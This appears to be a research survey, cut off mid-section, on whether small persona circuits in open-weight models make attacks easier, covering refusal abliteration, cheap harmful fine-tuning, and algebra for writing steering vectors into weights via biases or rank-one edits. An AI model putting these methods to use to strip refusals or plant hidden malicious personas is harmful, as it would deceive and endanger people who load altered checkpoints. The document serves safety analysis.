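# Small, localized persona circuits as an attack surface for open-weight models

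## Open weights, model internals and what counts as an easier attack

An open-weight model is a language model whose developer has published its parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. A developer who keeps a model on its own servers can update, restrict or withdraw it, but publishing the weights ends that control. As Hadley points out in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article on terrorist misuse of open-weight models, anyone with enough computing power can then adapt and redistribute the weights, and nobody can recall them. Each saved set of weights, whether the developer's release or someone's later alteration, is called a checkpoint.

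In 2025 and 2026, researchers searched inside these models for the parts that set the persona, the character expressed in a model's answers, including traits such as sycophancy or malice. Some found only a few such parts. *Steering at the Source*, a 2026 paper on persona control, reports that the same three attention heads were among the top contributors to every trait tested in Qwen2.5-7B, as were another three in Llama-3.1-8B. A persona circuit is a set of components that can be changed to alter the persona while leaving most other abilities intact.

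If a few components set a model's persona, publishing the weights might let attackers identify the few parts to change. They could try to write a malicious persona into the model, remove its refusal of harmful requests, or plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is in the input. Attackers could already attempt all three by training the model further, so the question is whether knowledge of the internals makes the attacks easier. That depends on what "easier" means and for whom.

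### The parts of a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer of the network adds its output to that vector. In the standard design,

$$h^{l+1} = h^{l} + f^{l}(h^{l}),$$

where $h^{l}$ is the vector on entering layer $l$ and $f^{l}(h^{l})$ is what the layer computes from it. Because layers add and do not overwrite, whatever an early layer writes stays available to later ones unless something cancels it.

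A layer consists mainly of attention heads and feed-forward neurons. An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. A feed-forward neuron works on one token at a time. It becomes active when the token's vector fits some pattern, and then adds a fixed vector scaled by how active it is. Both write through an output projection, a matrix that turns their results into a vector of the residual stream's length. In a model of this kind, only the output projections and the table that supplies each token's starting vector write to the stream, so the projections are the natural place to stop the model from writing something to it.

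Many large models of 2026 add a complication because they use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer holds many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model with about 320 billion parameters, has 288 experts in most of its layers, and each expert has its own output projection.

### Directions and the difference in means

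A direction is a vector in activation space (the space of possible residual-stream values) along which some behaviour varies. The usual way to find one is the difference in means. Take a set of prompts $A$ that brings out the behaviour and a contrasting set $B$ that does not, average the activations over each, subtract, and scale the result to length one:

$$r = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert}.$$

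For refusal, $A$ contains harmful requests and $B$ contains harmless ones. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used 128 prompts of each kind. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) used 256 of each on GLM-5.3-Flash.

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (2, 0), which gives the direction (1, 0). A new prompt with the vector (2.5, 4) then has a component of 2.5 along that direction, and its second number doesn't affect this. Activation steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs, $h' = h + \alpha r$, and leaves the weights unchanged. With $\alpha = -2$, the example vector becomes (0.5, 4). Directional ablation sets the component to zero, giving (0, 4), and an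 attacker can make it permanent by editing the weights that write the direction. When the target is refusal, practitioners call this abliteration. The edit is always on, so it affects behaviour on ordinary inputs without a trigger.

The subtraction captures any difference between the two sets of prompts, including subject matter and tone. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, lists such contamination among the reasons an edit may fail. Naming a direction after a behaviour is justified only if changing the direction changes that behaviour.

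### Localized is not the same as low-dimensional

One direction can control refusal even if no small part of the model does. Suppose a model has 100 output projections, and a harmful prompt moves the residual stream two units along the refusal direction. If a single projection supplies both units, refusal is localized, meaning that few parameters produce it. If each projection supplies 0.02 units, refusal is still low-dimensional, since it varies along one direction, but it is spread across all 100 projections. A persona can also be localized without being low-dimensional. For example, one attention head might write a persona along dozens of directions, a different one for each kind of conversation.

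GLM-5.3-Flash looks much more like the model with 100 small contributors. Shi and colleagues worked with one refusal direction, but their edited checkpoint changes all 12,479 matrices that write to the model's residual stream. They also removed the direction from the outputs of different groups of components while the model ran, and measured refusal on 256 harmful prompts that they had not used to find the direction. Removing it from the attention projections alone lowered the refusal rate by 0.039, from the ordinary and shared feed-forward projections alone by 0.016, and from the experts alone by 0.148. Removing it from all three together lowered the rate by 0.776, from 0.949 to 0.173, so nearly three quarters of the effect appeared only with the joint removal. Shi and colleagues warn that these results describe the intervention and do not show where the model represents refusal, but the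 results do rule out a short list of matrices as the explanation for the attack's success.

A low-dimensional behaviour can be easy to remove even when it is spread across the whole network, because a program can apply one projection to 12,479 matrices almost as readily as to one. Localization would still help an attacker by leaving fewer altered parts to notice, and it might spare unrelated abilities. Localization is also a matter of degree. Young cites an earlier estimate that about 3% of a model's parameters are critical to safety, which would still be about 240 million in a model with eight billion.

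### Who alters the weights

A user who alters their own copy of a model doesn't need to deceive anyone. They want answers that the released model would refuse to give, and they can keep trying until something works. Some published success rates are based on this kind of repeated attempt. Kuo and colleagues prepared up to 96 edited variants of an eight-billion-parameter model and counted a harmful request as answered if any variant answered it. This is a fair measure for a user who can try many variants, but it overstates success for anyone who has to choose a single checkpoint.

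A supplier distributes an altered checkpoint to other people. Many suppliers do this openly, which saves users the work of altering the model themselves. Young notes that Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, hosts many abliterated versions, and the edited GLM-5.3-Flash has "Uncensored" in its name. Concealment matters when recipients believe they are getting something else, such as an ordinary customer-service adaptation, and would discard the file if they knew what was in it. A supplier may also distribute a damaged model without knowing it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) includes the case of a well-meaning developer who publishes a model after harmless fine-tuning has weakened its refusals.

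An insider who alters the weights before release must get the change past the developer's own tests as well as past the public. The insider has a major advantage, though, because outsiders have no clean original to compare the altered release with. Someone who receives a file from a supplier can compare it with a reference checkpoint, meaning a trusted original.

### Five measures of "easier"

Attacks differ in skill, meaning how much the attacker has to know. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an adversary with machine-learning expertise and strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training by reward). Abliteration requires less skill because fully automated tools are public, but automation does not remove the need for skill altogether. On GLM-5.3-Flash, Shi and colleagues found that the conventional recipe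 appeared to produce a clean edit but reduced refusal by only 0.066 out of a possible 0.776.

Computing cost is the processor time and its price. Shi and colleagues estimate that, for that 320-billion-parameter model, an attacker would need eight H100s (Nvidia data-centre processors) and roughly five minutes to write to disk.

An attack's data requirement is the number of examples it needs and the work each one takes. Conventional harmful fine-tuning needs requests paired with compliant answers that somebody has to write or find, while computing a difference in means needs only the prompts.

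Damage to other abilities matters because a model that complies with every request but can no longer reason is of little use. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) showed in *TamperBench* that a test can mislead badly if it ignores this damage. When they tuned an attack on Qwen3-8B for harmfulness alone, the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%. They therefore counted only attacks that lowered a model's score by at most a tenth of its original value.

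Visibility is how easily someone else can notice the change, in the file or in the model's behaviour. It hardly matters to a user with a private copy, but it may be the deciding factor for a supplier or an insider. Anyone with both files can compare them and find that the edited GLM-5.3-Flash differs from the original in 24,921 of its 76,108 tensors (stored arrays of numbers). Legitimate fine-tuning also changes tensors, so a difference doesn't prove that the change was malicious.

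### The baseline: harmful fine-tuning

Any claim that model internals make an attack easier needs a baseline. For attacks on refusal, the natural baseline is ordinary harmful fine-tuning. The attacker gives the model harmful requests paired with compliant answers, computes how to change each parameter to make those answers more likely, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats. LoRA, a variant that needs less compute, freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices.

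Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing harmful requests was already inexpensive in 2023 and 2024. Shi and colleagues cite earlier results in which ten examples were enough on a hosted model, and less than $200 brought the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter chat model down to about 1%. More recent timings suggest a much lower cost. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 2,500 harmful samples took 62 seconds on four H200 processors. The run was meant to produce a deliberately harmful comparison model for a defence, and its duration doesn't show how well the fine-tuning worked. *Pick Your Poison* (2026), a study of backdoors planted through training data, prices about 76 hours on one H200 at $75–150. At that rate, the 62-second run costs between 7 and 14 cents. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each attack on each of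 their main models. Forty 62-second runs would cost less than six dollars, excluding the cost of testing the results.

Attacks also need less data than before. Dombrowski and colleagues used 51 harmful requests with compliant answers on Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, and removing their safeguards by fine-tuning or ablation raised compliance to as much as 95%. Hossain and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and plausibility. Their main experiment covered 21 models of up to about eight billion parameters, and each scored above 0.74 under at least one attack without losing more ability than the experiment allowed. On two larger models they used 64 examples, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B reached 0.93.

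In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduced the training data to a single prompt with no answer attached, and still removed the safety training of fifteen models of 7 to 20 billion parameters while largely preserving their usefulness. According to Microsoft's account of the work (2026), one prompt is enough because the model generates several answers to it, a second model scores them for directness and detail, and the scores are used to train the first model. The attacker needs less data but has to run a second model and use a more complex training method.

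Defences have hindered attackers less than their designers hoped. The developer has to build in a defence before release, after which the attacker controls every update to the model. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) continued the same harmful training on models with six different defences, and all 72 runs ended with a model more harmful than the one released. Some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general ability, and one defence kept harmfulness low on one model.

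Fine-tuning is so cheap partly because the attacker usually doesn't need to teach the model anything new. Kuo and colleagues observe that it often removes the refusal and leaves the model to use harmful knowledge from its original training. Wallace and colleagues treated removing refusals and adding capabilities as separate tasks. Further training reduced refusals by OpenAI's gpt-oss to near 0% without lowering its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The seven-figure computing budget they allowed their hypothetical adversary covered a wider programme, which included making the model better at biology and cyberattack. What an attacker gains by removing refusals therefore depends on what the model can already do, and by 2026 models could do a good deal. TechInformed reports that a joint British and American assessment found the open-weight model Kimi K3 could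 attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once it was directed to do so and given initial access.

Removing refusal from a small model already costs only cents, so an attack that targets the model's internals can save almost no money. It could still require less skill or do less damage to the model. Dombrowski and colleagues found some evidence that it does less damage. On harmless trivia questions, fine-tuned models typically gave answers rated 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the original model's, though the gap narrowed in larger models. Ablating the refusal direction left answer quality almost unchanged. Multiple-choice accuracy had not shown this difference.

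The baselines for the other two attacks are less settled. Training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code can shift a model's persona broadly, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that this happened consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. That shift is a side effect, and someone who trains directly for a malicious persona should do better. For backdoors, the 76 processor-hours in *Pick Your Poison* went into searching for the most effective poisoned examples in one small test setting. A less ambitious attacker could skip the search, but it took about a thousand times the processor time of the 62-second run, which leaves more room for a direct edit to use less compute.

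## How few parts of a model carry its persona

### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) introduced an automated way to find a direction for a character trait. Given the trait's name and a plain-language description, a program generates instructions that bring the trait out and opposing instructions that suppress it. The model answers the same questions under both, and the program takes the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of answers. *Steering at the Source* follows this procedure with five pairs of opposing instructions and 20 questions, which gives 200 answers per trait, and averages the activations over all the tokens of each answer. The resulting persona vector is not scaled to unit length like the direction $r$ defined earlier, so its length measures how far the trait moves the activations.

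Anthropic tested the vectors on two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, mostly for three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Adding the evil vector while a model ran led it to talk about unethical acts, adding the sycophancy vector led it to flatter the user, and adding the hallucination vector led it to make up facts. These effects justify naming each vector after its trait. The vectors also had some predictive value, since activity along the evil vector before an answer began tended to be high when the answer turned out evil.

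Subtracting a vector suppresses its trait. When Anthropic trained models on flawed data, such as maths problems with wrong answers, the models became more evil, more sycophantic and more inclined to invent facts. Subtracting the matching vector after training reversed these changes but could also lower scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Adding the vector during training worked better. Fitting the data then no longer required a shift in the model's persona, so the traits changed less and MMLU scores hardly moved.

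These experiments show that a persona trait is low-dimensional, but they don't show whether it is localized. A vector measured in the residual stream could come from three attention heads or from every earlier component. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) warns that part of such a vector may reflect the wording of the contrasting texts.

### The layer where the direction turns

*Steering at the Source* traced persona vectors back to the components that write them, in the same two models. The researchers used six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate, and a defeatist one they called "loser". GPT-4.1-mini gave each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for the trait and one for coherency, meaning how clear the text was. Three human annotators agreed with its rankings in about 92% of comparisons. However, each comparison paired an answer that scored above 80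 with one that scored between 10 and 30, so this check is only weak evidence that GPT-4.1-mini ranks answers with similar scores correctly.

The researchers computed a persona vector at the input and output of every attention and feed-forward block and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The vector in the residual stream changed direction gradually through the early layers, turned sharply at one attention layer, and then barely changed through the end of the network. That attention layer is in the second half of Qwen2.5-7B and near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B.

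To check whether a turn like this simply marks a stage of processing that all text goes through, the researchers repeated the measurement on ordinary activations from answers to 1,000 general questions. Llama showed no sharp turn at that point, and Qwen showed only a weak version of the pattern. They also added the persona vector to the output of one block at a time. Adding it at the attention layer where the direction turned strongly increased the trait, while adding it to feed-forward outputs had very little effect. The exception was hallucination in Qwen, where a neighbouring attention layer had the strongest effect.

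### Scoring the heads

An attention layer's output is the sum of what its heads write, so the next step was to divide the layer's persona vector among them. Let $f(o_i)$ be the difference in means for the result $o_i$ of head $i$, and let $W_i$ be that head's slice of the output projection. The head's contribution to the persona vector is then $c_i = f(o_i)W_i$. Averaging and matrix multiplication are both linear, so the contributions add up exactly to the layer's vector. The head contribution score is the dot product of a head's own contribution with that total:

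$$s_i = \Big\langle c_i,\ \sum_j c_j \Big\rangle.$$

For example, a layer might have three heads that contribute (3, 0), (2, 1) and (−0.5, 0.5), which sum to (4.5, 1.5). The first head scores 3 × 4.5 + 0 × 1.5 = 13.5, the second scores 9 + 1.5 = 10.5, and the third scores −2.25 + 0.75 = −1.5. The scores add up to 22.5, the squared length of the summed vector, so dividing each score by 22.5 gives shares of 60%, 47% and −7%. The third head's score is negative because it writes against the persona vector.

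The score favours heads that write long vectors. Cosine similarity would rank the head contributing (2, 1) above the one contributing (3, 0), at 0.99 against 0.95, because the first points closer to the direction of the total. The researchers therefore also ranked the real heads by cosine similarity and found the same ones at the top.

In each model, three heads stand out, all in the layer where the direction turned. The researchers named them Style Modulation Heads. For hallucination in Qwen, however, the researchers steered a different set of three heads in the neighbouring layer. They found such heads using only averages over the model's answers, which takes far less computing than switching heads off one by one.

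In Qwen2.5-7B, the three heads' slices of the output projection hold about 1.4 million of the model's 7.6 billion parameters, or 0.018%. Each head produces 128 numbers and the residual stream has 3,584, so one slice holds 128 × 3,584 = 458,752 parameters. The same calculation for Llama-3.1-8B gives about 1.6 million of 8 billion. Including the query weights, which help determine which earlier tokens a head draws on, would double these figures, but they would still be far below one earlier estimate that 3% of parameters are critical to safety. These counts leave out the layers below, which also affect what the heads write.

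### Steering through three heads

Strong steering tends to ruin a model's text. Qwen produced long strings of repeated words when a large multiple of the humour vector was added to its residual stream. Yet its MMLU score stayed within 0.5% of its original value for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths that made the text incoherent. The researchers suspected that a vector taken from the residual stream contains much information unrelated to the persona, and that steering through the heads would avoid this.

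They compared five places to steer. For each, they recorded how much of the trait they could produce while coherency stayed at 80 or above, and averaged the results over that range. With neutral instructions and an added vector to bring out a persona, the scores for evil and humour were as follows:

| Where the vector was added | Evil, Qwen | Humour, Qwen | Evil, Llama | Humour, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
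| Residual stream after feed-forward block | 14.3 | 17.8 | 18.4 | 25.9 |
| Residual stream after attention | 22.3 | 29.6 | 41.4 | 42.4 |
| Attention output | 25.8 | 28.9 | 23.0 | 22.8 |
| The three heads | 18.2 | 60.7 | 29.4 | 66.5 |
| The three heads plus opposing heads | 22.8 | 41.1 | 12.9 | 40.4 |

*Steering at the Source* reports that steering the heads worked best in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. All four exceptions came from amplifying a harmful trait: evil in Qwen, and evil, sycophancy and hallucination in Llama. The heads are clearly the best place to steer for humour, but for evil they ranked fourth out of five in Qwen and second in Llama, and no method scored above 41.4 out of 100. Evil is the trait closest to what someone implanting a malicious persona would want.

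Steering the heads appears to work much better for suppressing an evil persona than for creating one. When the researchers instructed Llama to be evil and then subtracted the vector, steering the heads scored 99.9, while the other methods ranged from 13.2 to 91.1. In Qwen, every method scored at least 98.8.

The effect on general ability followed a similar pattern. When the researchers suppressed a trait or amplified a harmless one, steering the heads preserved knowledge, fluency and instruction-following best. When they amplified harmful traits, steering the heads still preserved fluency best, but steering the residual stream sometimes did less damage to knowledge and instruction-following. The researchers conclude that harmful answers depend partly on the same mechanisms as factual reasoning, and not only on style.

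These steering results are also limited evidence of localization. Adding a fixed vector to a head's result changes the layer's output by that vector multiplied by the head's output slice, so steering three heads adds one fixed vector to the attention output. In the worked example, steering the two heads with positive scores would add multiples of (5, 1), while steering the whole layer would add multiples of (4.5, 1.5). The comparison shows that some vectors work better than others, and anyone could add the better vector without touching the heads. The researchers had to remove the heads to find out whether the model itself relies on them.

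### Switching the heads off

The researchers instructed the model to adopt a persona and then set the output of high-scoring heads to zero on every token. Trait scores fell sharply. Zeroing random heads, or high-scoring heads from layers where steering had little effect, left the persona almost unchanged. Coherency and MMLU scores held steady. These results are the study's best evidence that a model's persona depends on particular parts.

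The test covered more than three heads, though. In Qwen, the researchers tested the high-scoring heads of three attention layers in turn, because steering had been effective in all three. The claim that instruction-following survived applies only to the first two of those layers. MMLU is also weak evidence that the heads do nothing else, since scores had changed little even when steering destroyed the model's text. Coherency is a better check, but neither measure tests whether the model can still solve a mathematics problem step by step, write code or handle long documents.

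The persona in this test came from instructions in the prompt, and zeroing attention heads may simply have kept those instructions from influencing the answer. A persona trained into the weights might not depend on the same heads. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, describes a head that fits this explanation. Under each of three types of sycophantic persona, its attention to the persona description in the prompt rose by nearly the same amount. Another head's attention pattern changed more than any other's, but that head had no causal effect on the behaviour, so a large change in attention under a persona is not enough to show that a head produces the persona.

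### Larger models

The researchers also looked for such heads in Google's Gemma-3-12B and in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Both models had heads with high scores, but no single layer stood out. In Gemma, steering the attention output brought out a persona at six layers, and the persona vectors changed direction at several points that varied by trait. In the larger Qwen model, steering was effective at three attention layers. The best layer varied by trait, and the head contribution score only partly predicted which heads had an effect.

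*Steering at the Source* suggests that larger models have room to spread an ability over more layers. That may be right, but these two models also differ from the smaller ones in design, and two examples are too few to tell whether size or design is the cause. Neither model is close in size to GLM-5.3-Flash.

A persona spread over several layers still occupies far less than the whole network. If three heads mattered in each of Gemma's six layers, their output slices would contain roughly 18 million parameters, or 0.15% of the model. An attacker could easily edit that many, but would have more heads to find and might need a different set for each trait.

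### Persona neurons

Other researchers have also found personality in the feed-forward neurons. They mostly study the Big Five, the standard psychological dimensions of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each trait, an earlier method called NPTI changed about 20,000 of the roughly 459,000 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3-8B. In *DPN-LE*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) reduced this to about 1,400, half more active when the trait was high and half when it was low. They compared 1,000 pairs of high-trait and low-trait samples and kept the neurons whose activity differed both consistently and by a large amount.

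The smaller set worked nearly as well, averaging 9.11 on a ten-point scale for how strongly the answers expressed a trait, compared with 9.43 for NPTI. A detailed personality description in the prompt alone scored 9.35. The output weights of the 1,400 neurons total about 5.8 million parameters, nearly four times as many as those of the three heads in Llama-3.1-8B, and the neurons are scattered across some 20 layers.

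The figure of 1,400 depends partly on the cutoff Zheng and colleagues chose. In the first layer where high-trait and low-trait answers separated clearly, 21% to 41% of Llama's neurons differed strongly between the two, depending on the trait. The researchers kept only the top 0.5% in each layer. Keeping a fifth as many neurons lowered the average trait score from 8.59 to 7.55, while keeping six times as many raised it only to 8.68 and made the text less fluent. A small set of neurons is therefore enough to change the model's personality, although much of the network carries information about it.

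Changing fewer neurons reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. Llama answered 75% of questions correctly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. NPTI lowered this score by an average of 16 percentage points when it raised a trait and 41 points when it lowered one. Changing the smaller set lowered it by 10 and 5 points, respectively. Raising neuroticism alone still lowered it by 19 points, so even neurons chosen for their link to personality seem to contribute to mathematical ability.

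These findings appear to conflict with the work on attention heads. Zheng and colleagues raised the average trait score of Qwen2.5-7B from about 6 to 8.9 by changing feed-forward neurons, but *Steering at the Source* found that steering feed-forward outputs in the same model had very little effect. The two studies tested different traits, which may explain some of the gap. More importantly, *Steering at the Source* steered a single layer at a time, while Zheng and colleagues changed neurons in many layers at once. If each layer adds a small amount to the persona, changing any one of them will look ineffective even though changing them together works. Refusal in GLM-5.3-Flash behaved in much the same way.

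The relevant neurons also seem to vary with the subject of the conversation. In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted personality questions into 30 topics and identified persona neurons separately for each, in Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. When they plotted the patterns of activity, two topics within one trait could lie as far apart as two different traits. Similar topics lay close together, which suggests that the variation is more than noise. Choosing neurons to suit the topic raised Llama's average trait score to 9.59, compared with 9.43 for NPTI. The gain is small, so a fixed set of neurons probably captures most of the effect, at least on questions like these.

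*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) studied emotion in a model that processes both images and text. It identified 256 neurons that the model needed to recognise fear, then tested whether they affected how it assessed building hazards. Amplifying or removing these neurons changed recall of the "Red" hazard rating by only 0.027, while steering along a distributed direction changed it by 0.486. Emotion is not persona, but the result shows that neurons needed to recognise an emotion can have almost no effect on behaviour that the emotion influences.

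### Late layers and sparse features

Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, examined whole layers. They gave statements that matched or did not match 14 personas, covering personality, ethics and politics, to three models with seven or eight billion parameters and recorded the activations at the last token. The personas' activations differed strongly only in the final third of the layers. In Llama-3-8B's last layer, the ethical personas shared 17.6% of the activation vector's entries, while between 2.1% and 5.5% were unique to each political persona.

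In this experiment, the models read statements rather than answering in character, and the researchers did not alter any activations. The results therefore show where an observer can tell personas apart, which may not be where the model produces them. A signal added near the middle of the network can still be detected at the end. The late layers found by Cintas and colleagues are thus consistent with personas being produced in the earlier attention layer in Llama-3.1-8B, but do not confirm that the heads there are the source.

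Other researchers use sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a very large collection. Researchers try to work out the meaning of each direction, called a feature, from the texts that activate it most. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, applied a sparse autoencoder to OpenAI's GPT-4o. They first trained GPT-4o on bad advice in narrow fields, such as car maintenance, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They then looked for features that had become more active.

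The researchers selected 1,000 candidates from 2.1 million features, steered the model with each, and identified the ten that most strongly controlled the malicious behaviour. Adding the most effective one, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the retrained models suppressed them. This persona came from training rather than from an instruction in the prompt, a case that the work on attention heads did not cover.

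The ten features that Wang and colleagues identified, out of 2.1 million, are directions in the activations of the middle layer, the only layer they analysed. Any number of earlier components could have produced those activations, so the persona circuit may not be small. The finding is good evidence that a malicious persona can be low-dimensional, but we can infer little from it about how many parameters produce the persona.

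Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) traces a chain of such features in Claude Haiku 3.5. When the model was told that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27, it said it didn't know, although it normally answers correctly. The chain led from a feature for preschool students to features for young children, then speaking as a child, and finally not knowing the answer. Strengthening only the first feature made the model give its age as five. Anthropic presents this as a preliminary study of a single prompt.

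Murugan's *Persona Subgraphs* compared eight personas in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and found that any two shared about 21% of their features on average. Each persona also had between 620 and 1,369 features of its own, mostly in late layers, and amplifying these reliably changed the model's output. These counts are much larger than Wang and colleagues' ten partly because the studies had different purposes. Murugan mapped the features involved in a persona, while Wang and colleagues searched for the few that controlled it most strongly.

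These studies may not have found the same parts. They used different models and traits, and they counted different things. Attention heads and neurons are components of a model, with weights that someone can edit. Features are directions in a model's activations, and so is the Assistant Axis, which separates a model's default character from others. Personality subnetworks are subsets of the weights. Even in Qwen2.5-7B, which two of the studies used, nobody has tested whether removing the three heads also disables the persona neurons.

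### Circuits that serve many tasks

Even if a handful of attention heads are necessary for a persona, calling them a persona circuit would be misleading if they were also necessary for many other things. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits are specific to their tasks, using six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, and five models of two to four billion parameters. For each task, they identified a circuit made up of the most important components, where a component was a single attention head or feed-forward block. They then removed one task's circuit and measured the loss of accuracy on that task and on the others.

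The same components recurred in the circuits for different examples of a task, and for most tasks removing them harmed performance more than removing a random set of the same size and type. But removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit under the main method for identifying circuits, and by 5.4 points more under a second method. The circuits overlapped heavily, even between tasks as different as addition and science questions. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components. Fourteen of these were feed-forward blocks, and the other three were attention heads that appeared to have general-purpose roles.

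Individual neurons gave the opposite result. Removing a task's own neurons lowered performance by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's neurons, so these circuits were much more specific to their tasks. However, the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, so the neuron circuits for one task varied greatly from one input to the next. Wei and colleagues' finding that persona neurons change with the topic looks like a milder case of the same problem.

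Small and stable neuron circuits may still exist for simpler behaviours. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether Llama-3.1-8B matched a verb to a singular or plural subject. That task has a fixed form and two possible answers, while a persona has to affect answers on topics as different as cooking and politics, so it would be surprising if its circuit were equally small.

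The choice of method affects the answer too. Li and Subramani's two methods produced circuits for the same task that shared only 23% of their combined components, whereas the main method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. Some of the disagreement over where persona resides may therefore come from differences in method.

Li and Subramani did not test a persona, and their models were smaller than most of those in the persona studies. Removing the Style Modulation Heads also left coherency and MMLU scores largely intact, which is partial evidence that the heads are specific to persona. The evidence still lacks a comparison between tasks to show whether removing these heads harms a persona more than it harms other behaviours that depend on instructions in the prompt, such as writing in a given format or language. Li and Subramani note that their results apply less directly to methods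 that change a direction than to those that change whole components. Someone can add a persona vector without knowing which heads or neurons normally produce it, but rewriting the heads requires that knowledge and risks altering whatever else the model uses them for.

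## Writing a malicious persona into released weights

Activation steering changes a model's persona only while the software running the model keeps adding a vector to its activations. A user with a private copy controls that software, but a supplier usually doesn't, because recipients load the checkpoint into their own software, which won't add the vector. To reach those recipients, a supplier has to write the malicious persona into the weights.

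*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) treats this gap as a protection. It argues that persona vectors act on a running model without changing its weights, so attacks such as uploading a malicious model "do not apply". It also states that there are no known public reports of large-scale incidents caused by steering with persona vectors. The argument about uploads is too strong, because simple algebra converts several kinds of steering into weight changes.

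### Turning a vector into parameters

The easiest kinds to convert are those that multiply the activations. For an output projection $W$ and a direction $d$ of length one, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, write out two edits:

$$W' = W - a\,dd^{\top}W \qquad\text{and}\qquad W' = W + a\,dd^{\top}W.$$

The first removes a fraction $a$ of whatever the component writes along $d$, and the second amplifies it. Either edited matrix has exactly the same effect as steering the component's output. However, amplification can only scale what the component already writes along $d$. With $a = 1$, it turns an output of 2 into 4 but leaves an output of 0 unchanged. On ordinary questions, a well-behaved model may write almost nothing along its evil vector, or may even write against it, in which case amplification would push the model further from evil.

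Creating a persona that is absent takes a constant, meaning the same vector on every token whatever the input. Glass and colleagues say that a constant cannot be absorbed into weights, which is true of the matrices they edit. But a layer can also have a bias, a stored vector that it adds every time it runs. As *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out, steering a layer with bias $b$ by a multiple $m$ of the vector $v$ gives

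$$Wh + b + mv = Wh + (b + mv),$$

so replacing $b$ with $b + mv$ does the same job. Biases are parameters and travel with the checkpoint. Llama models have no biases in their output projections, though, so there the edit would add a tensor that the original lacks, and anyone who compared the two files would see it.

A matrix can also approximately add a constant vector when part of its input is steady. If the input always has a component of about $c$ along some unit vector $k$, adding $(\alpha/c)\,vk^{\top}$ to $W$ adds roughly $\alpha v$ to the output on every token. The added matrix has rank one because it is the product of one column and one row.

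Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes arrives at much the same solution. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters on Gemma-3-12B. One task was to choose consistently between risky and safe options. They recorded the vectors the adapter added at 40 token positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, and nearly all of them lay along one line. On every task without a backdoor, a single trained vector did at least as well as the adapter. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) notes that if fine-tuning adds a constant multiple of a persona vector, it is equivalent to steering.

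The change can vary with the input. *WAQS* (2026) describes a method that adjusts activations according to their current value, using an affine function (a matrix multiplication plus a constant). If steering turns a layer's output $h = Wx + b$ into $Ah + c$, a layer with weights $AW$ and bias $Ab + c$ produces the steered result directly. In principle, then, an attacker doesn't need to control the recipient's software. Whether the saved edit produces a convincing persona has to be tested.

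### Editing individual heads

The nearest thing to a saved edit of the persona heads is a method for improving models. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, compute a difference-in-means vector $v$ for the output of each attention and feed-forward block. They then change the output weights $W_i$ of each head or neuron by a rank-one matrix:

$$\Delta W_i = \lambda_i\,\hat v\,\hat k_i^{\top}, \qquad \hat k_i = \frac{W_i^{\top}v}{\lVert W_i^{\top}v\rVert}.$$

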